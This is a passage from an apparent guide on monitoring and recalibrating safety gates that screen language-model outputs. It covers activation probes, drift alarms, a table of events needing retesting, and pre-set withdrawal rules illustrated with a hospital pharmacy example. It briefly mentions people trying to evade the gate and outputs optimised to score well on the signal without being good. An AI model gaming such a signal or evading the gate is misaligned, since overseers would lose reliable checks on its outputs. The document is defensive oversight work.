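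A different kind of signal can find some of these mistakes. Sandoval and Topcu compared a probe that read only a safety classifier's score with one that read its activations. In all 12 comparisons, the second probe caught more of the harmful items that the classifier had passed, by 9 to 49 percentage points. They explain that the classifier often gave these items confident "safe" scores, so the first probe had little information for detecting them. Operators still need to audit a random sample of the low-score group, because the second signal will also miss some mistakes.

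The middle group can provide a warning with little extra work, since its cases get marked anyway. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) tested this on a system that reuses stored answers to customers' questions. The researchers tracked how often doubtful matches between questions turned out to be correct. Simple tests detected a change in this rate at one company partway through the test period and gave no false alarm at another, where it was stable. Such a monitor can't detect a new kind of confident mistake, because those cases never enter the middle group.

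### Events that call for new tests

Operators know about some changes in advance and shouldn't wait for an alarm. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists changes to expect after release, including new kinds of prompts and users, new documents for the model to search, model updates and attempts to misuse the system. Each change needs different tests.

| Event | Why the old results may not apply | What to do before relying on the gate again |
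|---|---|---|
| New model version or fine-tuning | The same score may now go with a different error rate | Mark fresh outputs, reset the threshold, and retrain any probe |
| New group of users, language or feature | The gate may meet cases it was never tested on | Send all of that group's outputs to the stronger check until a marked sample is ready |
| New instructions or documents for the model | Answers may change in length, format or content | Mark a sample produced with the new material |
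| Use of the signal to select or train outputs | Outputs may score well without being good | Mark outputs from the new system, selected in the way it will select them |
| Signs that people are trying to evade the gate | Past cases didn't include these attempts | Test the gate on the attempts and on variations of them |
| New purpose for the gate | An error may do more harm | Collect the evidence that the new use requires, as SR 26-2 suggests for bank models |

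*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) measured what happens when operators skip this step after changing models. The target was a miss rate of at most 10%. When the researchers replaced one small language model with a smaller one and kept the old model's calibration, the miss rate rose to 16.4%. Calibrating the new model on fresh data brought it down to 9.9%.

A small fresh sample may not be enough to set reliable thresholds. After retraining a model, Saeed and colleagues set new thresholds using 160 marked cases for each kind of task. On the model's original tasks, 11.6% of accepted answers were wrong, against a target of 10%. They describe certification on so few cases as fragile.

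A company that rents a model may not hear about every update. It can run the same 200 prompts each morning, with the same settings, and compare the scores with stored ones. This takes a few minutes, and nobody has to mark the answers. A change in the scores beyond their normal variation suggests that the provider has changed something.

### Deciding in advance when to withdraw the gate

By the time an alarm goes off, people may depend on the gate, and someone will argue that the bad result was a fluke. Operators should therefore write down before launch what result will end or restrict the gate's use, who can order this, and what will replace it. The hospital's rules might look like this:

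- If the sequential test raises an alarm, pharmacists check every answer from that day on.
- If a shown answer could have caused serious injury, the hospital suspends the gate for that type of question until someone has found the cause.
- If pharmacists mark fewer than 400 shown answers in a month, the gate's permission expires.
- The gate returns only after a fresh sample meets the original standard, with the same upper bound as before launch.

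The third rule matters because an absence of alarms is reassuring only if someone is marking cases. In one of Sandoval and Topcu's experiments, an alarm had to go off before anyone marked new cases. Two of the harmful categories they added set off no alarm, so there were no marks to show whether the gate was still working.

Those two categories came after several others. With each repair, the researchers had added the latest category to the traffic the monitor treated as normal, and in one run the added categories eventually made up more than half of that traffic. Operators who reset their baseline after every repair can accept a series of small declines without noticing the total, so they should keep comparing the gate with the standard it met at launch.

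Sandoval and Topcu set their repair rules in advance. After an alarm, they labeled 300 cases, retrained the probes and tested them on another 300. They accepted the repair if the share of harmful items caught was at most 5 percentage points below its old level and the share of harmless items blocked was at most 5 points above its old level. After four failed attempts, they retrained the classifier itself. Of 100 episodes, 79 ended in an accepted repair. But with only 300 test cases, the share of harmful items caught had a standard error of 3 to 7 points, so some repairs probably passed or failed by chance.

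Making the threshold stricter is not a reliable alternative to withdrawal. Saeed and colleagues tightened it automatically after an alarm. On general-knowledge questions, the share of trials in which a small model exceeded its 10% error target fell from 98% to 44%. For a larger model, the share fell only from 100% to 84%, and on one other task the small model did worse with the stricter threshold. Moving the gate to a less risky use is usually safer. The hospital could stop using it to release answers but still use it to decide which answers pharmacists read first.

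When the hospital withdraws the signal, it also has to deal with the answers it has already shown. If the alarm goes off on the ninth day, the problem may have started on the first, so the hospital needs a record of which answers it showed and to whom. It should recheck the riskiest answers, such as those about doses, and warn the doctors who received wrong ones.

All of this depends on having people who can take over. If the gate shows 770 answers a day and a pharmacist needs six minutes to check each one, withdrawing the gate creates 77 hours of work a day, enough for about ten pharmacists. A hospital that no longer has those pharmacists will be under pressure to keep using the gate after it fails. It should either keep enough staff available or plan to switch the service off, and rehearse the changeover.
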